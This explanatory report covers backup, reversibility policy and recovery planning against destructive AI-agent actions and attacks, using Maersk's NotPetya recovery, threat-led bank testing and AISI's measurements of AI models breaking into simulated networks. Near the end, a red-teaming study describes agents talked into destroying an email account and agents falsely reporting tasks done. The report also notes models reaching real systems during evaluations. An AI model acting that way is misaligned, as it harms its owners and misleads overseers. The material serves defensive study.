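The other 11 all depended on the assumption that fetching a web page can leak data, for example in the page's address. Without that assumption, their program also caught 18. The replay is a good reason to watch web requests, but it provides little evidence about the value of sorting actions by reversibility.

Approval requests didn't fall either. In 1,209 runs without attacks, the program would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Few of the changes were restorable, and saving copies of files beforehand would have avoided only one request. Coding agents should benefit more because many of their changes are to files in one folder, which version control can restore. The replay included no coding tasks, so this is untested.

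*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried a stricter policy that refuses an action unless it appears reversible. Before each change, POLAR searches a hand-written table for a sequence of steps that would undo that change. It scores each step from 0 to 1, uses the lowest score for the whole sequence, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the shop, it often blocked agents from processing returns, which customers may legitimately request. At the airline, a version that refused nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080, so the search may have helped only by making agents more cautious. Many irreversible actions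 are what the user wants, which is a good reason to ask the user about them instead of refusing them.

Both policies depend on correct labels. If somebody labels an irreversible action as restorable, it runs without review, and the same thing happens every time an agent uses the tool. In POLAR, one missing entry in the table can have this effect. Suppose that wrong labels let a share m of irreversible mistakes skip approval and that the reviewer catches a share c of the rest. The share caught is then

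c·(1 − m)

If the reviewer is as good as Anthropic's classifier was in its experiment (89%) and 10% of the mistakes are mislabelled, this is 0.89 × 0.9, or about 80%.

Nobody knows the value of m, but the available evidence is discouraging. Sufi reviewed 150 of the draft labels with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were more severe in 67 and were less severe in six. He agreed with one of the 31 "restorable" labels and changed 15 to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and five to "irreversible".

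This doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved most of the AI's suggested ratings in batches. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as whether an automatic notification means an outsider has seen the change. Still, if two passes over the same tools disagree this much, a company should test either set of labels before letting an agent act on it.

Waghmare and Sufi found in their own tests that some labels depend on the circumstances. The draft registry labeled saving a change in Git as restorable, but the documented undo command lost part of the record when the user was merging two versions. Closing a browser tab was harder to classify. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it recovered no text from a more elaborate editor in any of the three.

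The system treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible (R4). This is safer than assuming the tool's actions can be undone, but every harmless tool classed as R4 adds approval requests and brings back the fatigue that the policy was supposed to reduce.

A better way to reduce approval requests is to label a tool "restorable" only after it passes a test. An engineer can run the action on a copy of the system, have a colleague make a later change, undo the action with the agent's permissions, and check both the restored data and the colleague's work. Tools that fail still need approval. The engineer should repeat the test whenever a supplier changes how its service works. Railway's volume deletion would have failed in April 2026, but would probably pass now if the engineer cancelled it within 48 hours.

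## Faults chosen by an attacker: Maersk and NotPetya

The losses at PocketOS, GitLab and UniSuper began with mistakes, and each company recovered because the mistake happened not to affect every copy of its data. An attacker tries to destroy every copy. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya destroyed most of the Windows computers at A.P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish company that ships about one in five of the world's containers. Maersk had about 150 synchronised copies of the servers that controlled access to its network, and only one survived.

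NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but its purpose was destruction. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the American and British governments blamed Russia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the damage at about $10 billion across at least 65 countries, with three-quarters of the reported infections in Ukraine. Maersk was probably a bystander. Its Ukrainian office used a local tax program whose updates the attackers had taken over.

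### Seven minutes

The infected update reached a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office on June 22 and did nothing visible for five days. On June 26, an administrator with rights over the whole network logged in to inventory the server, then logged off. The next day, NotPetya used that administrator's credential to spread. Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the malware infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, by which time it had basically run out of things to infect.

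That is almost 150 machines a second. Most of the damage was done within an hour, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, although Banks later said it took six to eight. In the Copenhagen office, eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

The reported counts differ. Banks also said that the attack destroyed 49,000 laptops and 3,500 of 6,200 servers, although 6,200 is fewer than the 7,000 he described as infected. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, spoke of 4,000 new servers and 45,000 new PCs, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Maersk probably lost around 3,500 to 4,000 servers and 45,000 to 49,000 PCs.

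Maersk's IT executives had warned before the attack about outdated software and too few barriers inside the network, according to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study that relies partly on press reports. The company budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because the work didn't count towards the targets that determined the executives' pay.

Banks guesses that the attack would have hit 400 to 500 machines, less than 1% of the actual number, if administrators had received their powers only for limited periods, as at his previous employer. Nobody can check the guess, but the reasoning is sound. It also applies to the PocketOS token, which, like the administrators' credentials, could do far more than the task required.

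### The directory servers

Maersk's Windows computers depended on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for recording which users and devices belong to a network and what each may use. About 150 servers, called *domain controllers*, held copies of the directory and sent each other every change. If one broke, Maersk could restore it from the others.

This design works well against broken disks, fires and floods, which rarely strike 150 places at once. But a copy has to stay connected to stay up to date, so every up-to-date copy was on the network NotPetya was spreading through. The controllers also ran similar software, and the same administrators controlled them all. Steinberg and colleagues report that the recovery team found backups of most individual servers but none of a domain controller, because Maersk had never planned for losing every domain controller at once.

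Most of the company's data survived. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, the attack didn't touch the mainframes, the Linux servers or the central storage. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* quotes Maersk's chief executive as saying there was "no data breach or data loss". But the index of the backups was on an infected server, and without the directory, staff had no easy way to get at the logistics data. An audit that only counted backup files would have missed this problem.

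The one surviving domain controller was in an office that had lost its electricity. Steinberg and colleagues place the office in Ghana and write that its internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee took the disk to Nigeria, where a colleague collected it and flew to Britain. Banks and Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, both say the controller was in Lagos, Nigeria. They are more likely to be right about their own company, though they disagree about whether the disk travelled on a corporate jet or in first class. In every version, the power cut was a coincidence, and Banks estimates that it saved as much as four weeks.

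### Rebuilding and its cost

Banks described the first month of the recovery at a conference covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Other sources give the date of full recovery.

| Time after the attack | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1–3 days | Staff retrieve the surviving directory and design a new Windows installation |
| 4–9 days | They rebuild the directory and set up 2,000 laptops |
| 2 weeks | All global applications work again |
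| 4 weeks | All laptops are rebuilt |
| 2–3 months | Full recovery |

Some services came back sooner. Maersk announced that it could reopen its key applications after about five days, according to *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017). Snabe's widely repeated claim that Maersk reinstalled everything in ten days is hard to reconcile with the four weeks needed for the laptops. Powell considered nine days to recover the directory "not good enough" and thought the target should be 24 hours.

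The recovery ran into small problems that a drill could have exposed. The office phones used the dead network, so Banks had an assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper. The team planned to send out the new Windows installation on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Maersk's continuity plan assumed that some technology would still work. The company now keeps its plan for operating without computers separate from its plan for restoring them.

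Maersk's ships kept sailing, although the attack disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals. Employees took bookings by WhatsApp and Gmail and kept records on paper. Snabe said that volume fell by 20%, according to Supply Chain Dive. Banks says that 95% of containers still arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the documents afterwards. He credits the company's openness about the attack for their cooperation. This was resilience in Wildavsky's broad sense, which backup software could not have provided.

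Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* estimates that the attack reduced profits by $250–300 million. In 2019, Banks put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for the recovery, and in 2025 he put it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The annual report is the safest source because it was a formal statement to investors soon after the event. Its figure excludes other companies' losses. The head of an American trucking association put truckers' unreimbursed costs alone in the tens of millions of dollars.

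### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic of backups usually assumes *independence*, which means that losing one copy makes it no more likely that the others are lost too. Suppose a company has three copies of its data, and each has a 5% chance of being unusable when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. Now suppose one administrator's credential can delete all three, and there is a 2% chance that somebody steals it and uses it that way. The total risk is

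0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

which is about 160 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the *common cause*, the single event that destroys every copy. A fourth copy under the same credential would cut the risk from independent failures to about one in 160,000, but the total would still be 2%. Maersk had about 150 copies, and the number hardly mattered.

Moving one of the three copies under a separate credential helps much more. If that credential also has a 2% chance of theft, independently of the first, the risk of losing everything falls to about 0.15%. The improvement disappears if an attacker who has one credential can use it to find the other.

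Common-cause failures also happen without an attacker. One empty filter wiped Google's machines at sites around the world, and one expired subscription deleted both of UniSuper's zones. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, sorts faults into random errors, well-meant human mistakes, software bugs and malicious actions, and points out that automation without a safety check can look just like an attacker. Unlike a bug, which triggers a common cause by accident, an attacker searches for one.

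NotPetya was only partly a chosen fault. Its makers designed it to destroy as many machines as possible, but there is no sign that they studied Maersk's domain controllers. An attacker who had studied them could have waited until the one taken offline by a power cut was running again, then destroyed it with the rest.

### Three hundred clean tests

A company that has injected hundreds of faults without a failure may feel ready for an attacker too. As with a run of clean restorations, that record puts an upper limit on the failure rate p, which is the rate at which n clean tests in a row would have only a 5% chance:

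(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule is less accurate for short records. After ten clean restorations, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

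But the limit applies only to faults chosen the same way as the tested ones. Suppose a system can suffer 10,000 different faults, and exactly one of them destroys both the data and the backups. A team that tests 300 at random has about a 3% chance of including that one, so it will very probably see no failures. The 1% limit is correct for random faults, which cause failure 0.01% of the time. But an attacker who knows about the fatal fault will use it on the first attempt, so the failure rate will be 100%.

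Running more random tests is a poor remedy, because the team would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of hitting the fatal fault once. It would do better to start from the loss, as hazard analysis does, and list every credential and command that could reach all the copies. That might take an afternoon for a company like PocketOS.

### Removing the best-connected nodes

The best-known demonstration that random and chosen faults have different effects is a physics paper, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000). It compares two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, most nodes have a similar number of links. In the other, called *scale-free*, a few hubs have a great many links and most nodes have only a few. The paper measures how removing nodes changes each network's diameter, defined as the average number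 of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

Removing the best-connected 5% of nodes doubled the diameter of the scale-free network, while removing 5% at random left it almost unchanged, since a random choice nearly always picks a node with few connections. In the more even network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. On a map of the internet, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no noticeable effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the diameter.

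Later researchers accepted the mathematics but doubted that it described real systems. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, noted that a router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, but not many fast ones. The routers with the most links therefore tend to be at the edge of the internet, where they connect local customers, so losing one does mostly local damage. Doyle and colleagues considered it a more serious weakness that someone could exploit the shared mechanisms that normally keep the network running. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 real networks and found the strongest kind of evidence for scale-free structure in only 4%.

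Maersk's case fits the critics' version better. Losing Active Directory was dangerous because tens of thousands of computers relied on it for permission to do anything, and counting cables would not have revealed that. A company that wants to find its weak points should therefore rank its systems by what would stop without them. The original result still supports the more modest conclusion that the same system can be very robust to random losses but very fragile to ones an attacker chooses.

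### Machines that send false messages

Computer scientists have designed systems for the case where an attacker controls some of the machines. A machine with a *Byzantine fault* can do anything, including sending different answers to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. They proved that if the generals can't sign their messages, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals in total.

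Castro and Liskov (1999) built a practical version in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Its messages are signed, but it still needs 3f + 1 machines because it allows for a network that can delay messages for a long time. The reasoning is short. With n machines, f of which may be faulty, the system can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty machines may never answer. But the missing replies might come from honest machines that are merely slow, in which case f of the replies received are false. The honest replies then number n − 2f, and they must outnumber the false ones:

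n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

Tolerating one faulty machine takes four, and tolerating two takes seven.

The guarantee holds only for up to f faulty machines. If Maersk's 150 domain controllers had used such a scheme, it would have tolerated 49 faulty ones, but NotPetya disabled all but one. Castro and Liskov acknowledged that their method assumes machines fail independently. To make that plausible under attack, they advised giving each machine different software and a different operating system, master password and administrator. Few companies go that far, because it means paying for and maintaining several versions of the same service.

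Byzantine fault tolerance makes the honest machines agree on which authorised commands to run and in what order, but it doesn't check whether those commands are wise. If an agent with a valid credential tells a database that uses it to delete every customer record, the machines will agree on the request and carry it out. The scheme is therefore almost no defence against a hijacked agent, though it is a good one against a hijacked server.

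### How often attackers go for backups

Ransomware gangs have a direct reason to attack backups, because they earn more when victims can't restore their data. Most of the figures on these attacks come from companies that sell protection. One of them, Sophos, paid for a survey of 2,974 IT professionals whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. In *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (2024), 94% said that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. 57% of those attempts succeeded, so about 54% of all the victims had their backups compromised.

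Veeam, which sells backup software, paid for a 2025 survey of 1,300 organisations, 900 of them recent victims. Its report found that attackers had targeted backups in 89% of cases and had altered or deleted an average of 34% of victims' backup repositories.

Both companies benefit if customers worry about their backups. Victims may also misjudge what attackers attempted, since a failed attempt can leave little trace. But the surveys would have to be very wrong for attacks on backups to be rare.

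Sophos also found that the median recovery cost was $3 million for victims whose backups were compromised and $375,000 for the rest. Other damage probably explains some of that gap, because an attacker who can reach the backups has usually reached many other systems too.

These surveys affect estimates of r, the share of a loss that restoration recovers. A company whose drills succeed 95% of the time can't assume the same rate in a ransomware attack, because the drills test backups that nobody is attacking. In an attack, the chance that the backups are damaged may be closer to half.

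### Offline and unalterable copies

Banks concluded that a backup attached to the network can't be considered safe. The traditional solution is an *offline copy*, which no network connection reaches. The Lagos server was one by accident. Companies with their own hardware can maintain one by rotating disks each week, so that one disk is always unplugged.

An offline copy is always somewhat out of date. With a weekly rotation, a company could lose a week of orders. Staff also have to connect the disk to update or test it, and an attacker who is already inside can wait for that moment. Banks added that cloud customers can disconnect a backup fairly easily but have trouble reconnecting it.

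An *immutable backup* stays online, but the storage service blocks any change or deletion before a set date. Amazon's documentation for its version, S3 Object Lock, describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still remove the lock. In compliance mode, not even the account owner can, and the only way to delete the data early is to close the account. Compliance mode is a very good barrier against an agent whose credential is stolen or grants too much access. But the exception for closing the account matters, because UniSuper's loss began with the deletion of a whole subscription.

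A lock protects only what is already in storage. An attacker can switch off new backups and wait for the old ones to expire, or delete the key to an encrypted backup so that nobody can read it. Someone therefore has to notice when backups stop arriving, which GitLab's staff failed to do. Locks also make mistakes harder to fix. If somebody backs up a customer's medical records by accident, the company can't remove them until the lock expires.

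### Separate administrators

APRA wants no single person or account to be able to delete both the live data and the backups. Adding a second administrator with a second password is often not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that whoever controls Active Directory gains privileged access to every system and user it manages. If both administrators have accounts in the same directory, an attacker who controls it can take over both. The backup system therefore needs its own accounts, outside the directory.

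Joyner and colleagues write that the defences are the same for a malicious insider and for an outsider with stolen credentials. They should also be the same for an AI agent that an attacker has manipulated, because the storage service receives only a valid credential and a command.

Separation can slow recovery. If only two people can open the backups and both are on a plane, the company has to wait, as Google's teams did when the earthquake drill cut off all the approvers. Separation also doesn't protect against two people who collude, or one who persuades the other to go along.

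Barriers inside the network limit the damage before anything is restored from backups. After the attack, Maersk installed software that automatically disconnects a suspicious device before anyone questions its owner. Banks reports that when similar malware infected an employee's computer in Russia in November 2018, no other device was affected. This is weak evidence, since it is a single incident and the malware was different. But when an attack spreads in seven minutes, only automatic disconnection is fast enough to limit the damage.

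### Slow corruption and stolen data

An attacker can defeat all of these copies by damaging the data slowly, for example by changing a few suppliers' bank details each week. Once the last good backup expires, all the remaining ones contain damaged data, even if they are offline, locked and under a separate administrator.

The usual response is *long retention*, which means keeping some copies for many months. A company that keeps monthly copies for a year and notices the damage after 60 days would still have a clean copy from before the intrusion. But that copy would be at least two months old, and staff would have to work out when the intrusion began and which later changes were genuine. Google's security company Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median intrusion it investigated in 2024 went undetected for 11 days. GitLab's 14 days of backups would cover a little more than half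 of such cases.

Idaho National Laboratory warns that backups made after malware has altered a system will hamper recovery. Even a clean backup may contain the weakness that let the attacker in, so Joyner and colleagues caution that rolling back can reintroduce a vulnerability that engineers had already fixed. After an accident, a team should usually restore the last good version as quickly as possible, but after an attack it has to repair that version before reconnecting it, so recovery takes longer than in an ordinary drill.

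None of this helps with stolen data. In Sophos's 2024 survey, attackers also stole data in 32% of the cases where they encrypted it. A victim who restores every file from backup can still face a threat to publish them. Extra copies make theft somewhat easier, since each is another place to steal from. Encrypting the backups and keeping the key elsewhere reduces that risk, but then the company has to protect the key as carefully as the data.

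## Drills against an intelligent opponent

Restore drills and fault injection cover only the losses that somebody thought to rehearse, and an attacker looks for others. A drill can cover some of these if an opponent chooses the fault. Regulators in Britain and the European Union already require many of the most important banks to hire people to attack them. AI agents can now do some of the same work for a few hundred dollars.

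### Impact tolerances

British financial regulators assume that disruption will happen. They require banks and insurers to list their *important business services*, such as letting customers make payments, and to set an *impact tolerance* for each one. The tolerance is the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm to customers or the financial system becomes intolerable. Firms must express it as a length of time and can add other measures. Since March 2025, they have been required to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

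An impact tolerance is like a target for recovery time, but it applies to the service rather than the computers behind it. If a bank's payment software takes four days to rebuild and the tolerance is two days, the bank can rebuild faster or find another way to make payments in the meantime, much as Maersk took bookings by WhatsApp while its systems were down. The firm also can't excuse a long outage by showing that the cause was unlikely. This rule suits AI agents well, because nobody knows how often one will delete the wrong thing.

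Like the availability formula, a time limit does not cover lost data unless the firm adds a measure for it. A firm trying to meet the limit may even reconnect a restored system before anyone has checked the records. UniSuper would have badly missed a two-day limit, although it lost no member data. A tolerance for destructive actions should therefore cap both downtime and data loss, for example at two days of outage and one hour of lost transactions.

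A deadline that suits one bank may be too long for the banks that depend on it. After a cyber stress test in 2024, regulators told the most important firms to take into account the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee's own tolerance for disruption to payments and settlement. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that customers may be unable to move wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial firms, to another provider.

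### Hired attackers

Firms could meet their tolerances on paper by imagining easy scenarios. *Threat-led penetration testing* makes that harder, because specialists attack the firm in the way its likeliest real attackers would. Britain's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes how it works:

1. The firm lists its important business services and the systems behind them. It assesses the possible impact of an attack to decide which systems the testers should target and what they should try to do there.
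2. An independent intelligence company works out who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, then writes attack scenarios.
3. A penetration-testing company carries out the scenarios.
4. The firm fixes the weaknesses while the regulators supervise.

Almost nobody at the firm knows about the test, so the defenders respond as they would on an ordinary day. A small control group manages the test and must tell the regulators immediately if the secret gets out.

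The EU's version is part of its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces the main rule.

| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms the regulators ask, volunteers, and some firms that have had an incident | Firms their regulator identifies; the smallest are exempt |
| How often | When the regulators ask | At least every three years, unless the regulator changes this |
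| Where | Live systems | Live systems |
| Targets | Systems behind important business services | Several or all critical or important functions |

The active attack in an EU test must last at least 12 weeks, according to Springlex's copy of the detailed rules (2025). According to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the most significant banks must always use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff but must hire outsiders for every third test.

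Both schemes start from the harm an attack could do, as hazard analysis does, so they can find faults that random injection would almost certainly miss. CBEST's guide also recommends simulating attackers who already have privileged access, such as malicious insiders. This is the closest that existing rules come to a drill for an AI agent with a valid credential.

But CBEST tests stop before any destruction. They assess how well a firm protects its systems, detects an attack and responds to it. Testers can show that they could have deleted a bank's customer accounts, but they can't delete them, so nobody learns how long restoring them would take.

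A bank could find out by adding a recovery drill. The testers would list every system and backup they had reached, and the recovery team would try to rebuild the service in a separate environment without using anything on the list. Neither scheme appears to require this.

Three years is also a long gap between tests. If a bank does the minimum, testers attack it about 8% of the time, and its software and credentials keep changing between tests.

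### What the testers keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers exploited basic weaknesses, including unpatched systems, weak passwords and helpdesks that did little to check who was asking for help. Poorly tuned monitoring made firms less likely to notice an attack early.

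Several of the findings could describe PocketOS. Some firms had no effective barrier between development and production systems. Some gave accounts more access than they needed, and staff stored credentials in spreadsheets and shared folders. Large, closely supervised companies made the same mistakes as a small software business, so untested companies have probably made them too.

The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. They don't report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, or how often the testers reached a system that an important service depended on. The findings therefore show which weaknesses still exist, but not how common they are.

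In American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the regulators say their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. This could mean that the tests don't lead to lasting repairs, or just that different firms take part each year. The regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, and they want firms to check that a fix has reduced the risk.

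The firms also scored their own *threat intelligence*, which is their knowledge of who might attack them and how, and their scores were above the targets in every area. But a firm can know its likely attackers well and still defend itself poorly, for example by keeping passwords in a spreadsheet.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Few companies can afford to hire skilled human attackers for 12 weeks. AI models are much cheaper, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well they attack simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run.

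AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) gives the counts and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

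| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck is a poor explanation for the 12 successes in a row, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of achieving that.

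Progress has been quick. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI test, though AISI reported at the time that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The test network was small and weakly defended, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The conditions on Zero Energy favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the models will do for the public, so an ordinary user would not get the same results. That protection may not last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. If the gap is the same for Zero Energy, an open-weight model will solve it around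 mid-2027.

Nobody was defending the network during the runs, which is probably the most important caveat. Fifteen hours is enough time for an alert security team to disconnect an intruder, whereas Maersk had only seven minutes during NotPetya. But an attack that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 9:30 on Saturday morning. Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, reports that adding AI defenders to simulated networks cut attackers' success from 100% to between 0% and 55%. The company has an interest in that result and the range is very wide, but defenders plausibly help.

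A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. This matters more for estimating how well they could break in from outside than for assessing the risk from a company's own agents, which start with valid access.

AISI had told the models to attack, so the result is evidence of what a hijacked or malicious agent could do, but is little evidence of how often agents cause harm during ordinary work. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also reports that real attacks had not risen noticeably by September 2026, although software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates.

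### Blast-radius limits that rely on the network

Many companies limit the damage from a break-in by *segmentation*, which means dividing a network so that the break-in can't easily spread from one part to the rest. The CBEST findings show that some large firms segment their networks badly, and Zero Energy suggests that even good segmentation may not be enough. A network barrier is better thought of as holding for a while, or some of the time, than as a fixed limit on the damage.

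An attacker makes the damage limit much less effective in the invented example from the start of this report. When approval and backups both did badly, limiting each destructive action to $100,000 worth of data cut the loss from $9.18 million to $1.08 million. If an attacker controls the agent, and the agent crosses the barrier that the limit depends on half the time, the average damage within reach rises to $550,000 and the loss to $5.13 million. If the agent always crosses the barrier, the limit doesn't reduce the loss.

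Segmentation is still worth the trouble. It stops many mistakes, because a clean-up script with the wrong setting doesn't look for a way around a barrier. It also slows attackers, which gives defenders time to notice them.

A company should also plan for an opponent who controls every machine on its network, and keep at least one copy of its data that none of those machines can delete. An offline disk qualifies, and so does a locked backup whose credentials are never stored or used on the network, but a backup server behind an internal firewall does not.

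### Agents of Chaos

Someone can also talk an agent into doing damage. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a two-week experiment they ran in February 2026, in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents and tried to break them. Four of the agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, a chat account, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access on its own virtual machine.

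The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases. The agents' destructive behaviour included taking damaging system-level actions, changing files, and using up resources until a service stopped working.

In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email about a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher to confirm, went ahead, and lost access to its mail.

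The reset was destructive and useless for its purpose. It disabled only the email program on the agent's own machine, and the agent did not reliably check that the secret was gone. If the messages survived at the email provider, the owner could have recovered them by setting the program up again. The agent probably couldn't have done so alone, since creating the accounts had taken a lot of human help.

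The agent had asked for approval from the person making the request instead of from its owner. A confirmation step gives no protection if the system doesn't check who is confirming.

Several agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Some disclosed sensitive information, which cannot be undone.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, so their cases don't provide a failure rate. They also let untrusted people communicate with the agents, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran them. An owner who follows that advice should have less trouble.

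The experiment is a good model for a drill in that each agent had a separate machine with 20 GB of storage, so the researchers could try anything without risking their own files. On a personal computer, the same software can by default access all the owner's files and credentials.

### Using agents to run the drills

Defenders can use the same models to attack their own systems. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, a bank could run 156 weekly attacks in the three years between compulsory EU tests for about $26,000 in model usage. However, a real bank's network is bigger than AISI's, and staff would have to read the results.

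AISI tried this on its own research platform in a two-week exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Several models, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, looked for weaknesses in a staging copy that had the same defences as production but no real data. For less than £150, one model found a previously unknown five-step route to other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

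AISI also used the copy to test its alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour. Of all the published exercises, this comes closest to the experiment of injecting a destructive agent. AISI measured what an agent could reach and whether anyone would notice, but not whether engineers could restore the data.

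Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers do. As Martin summarises his argument, an attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and loses little if it fails. A defender often can't tell whether a change has made the system safer, and a bad change to a live system can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

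This objection is strong against letting agents repair live systems, but weaker against letting them run drills. On a disposable copy, the defender has the same advantages as the attacker, because it is clear whether the agent deleted every backup and a failed attempt harms nobody.

Chismon's objection also applies to fixing what a drill finds, because engineers can change live systems only as fast as they can check the changes. AISI ran into an earlier bottleneck in sorting the reports. Having a model simply read the source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were minor or impossible to exploit. Sorting them took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that what had been the easiest method to start became the most laborious. A company that can investigate only ten attacks therefore gains little from running 156.

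The NCSC hopes to automate more of this work. Its plan, described in Computer Weekly, is to pair an agent that finds weaknesses with one that defends against them, possibly without human intervention. But Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

Good drill results also go out of date quickly. A company that had tested Zero Energy's design with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail, but the next model would have broken in every time. Repeated drills with one model also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because the model may overlook the same route each time. AISI found that different models had different strengths, and CBEST's regulators encourage firms to change testing companies for a similar reason. A company should therefore use more than one model in its drills and repeat them with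 each major new model.

The copy used for a drill needs barriers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, because models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Models also sometimes infer that they may be in a test, so a drill with a company's own agent is a weaker guide to how that agent will behave at work. Running the drill with a script that has the agent's credential avoids that problem.
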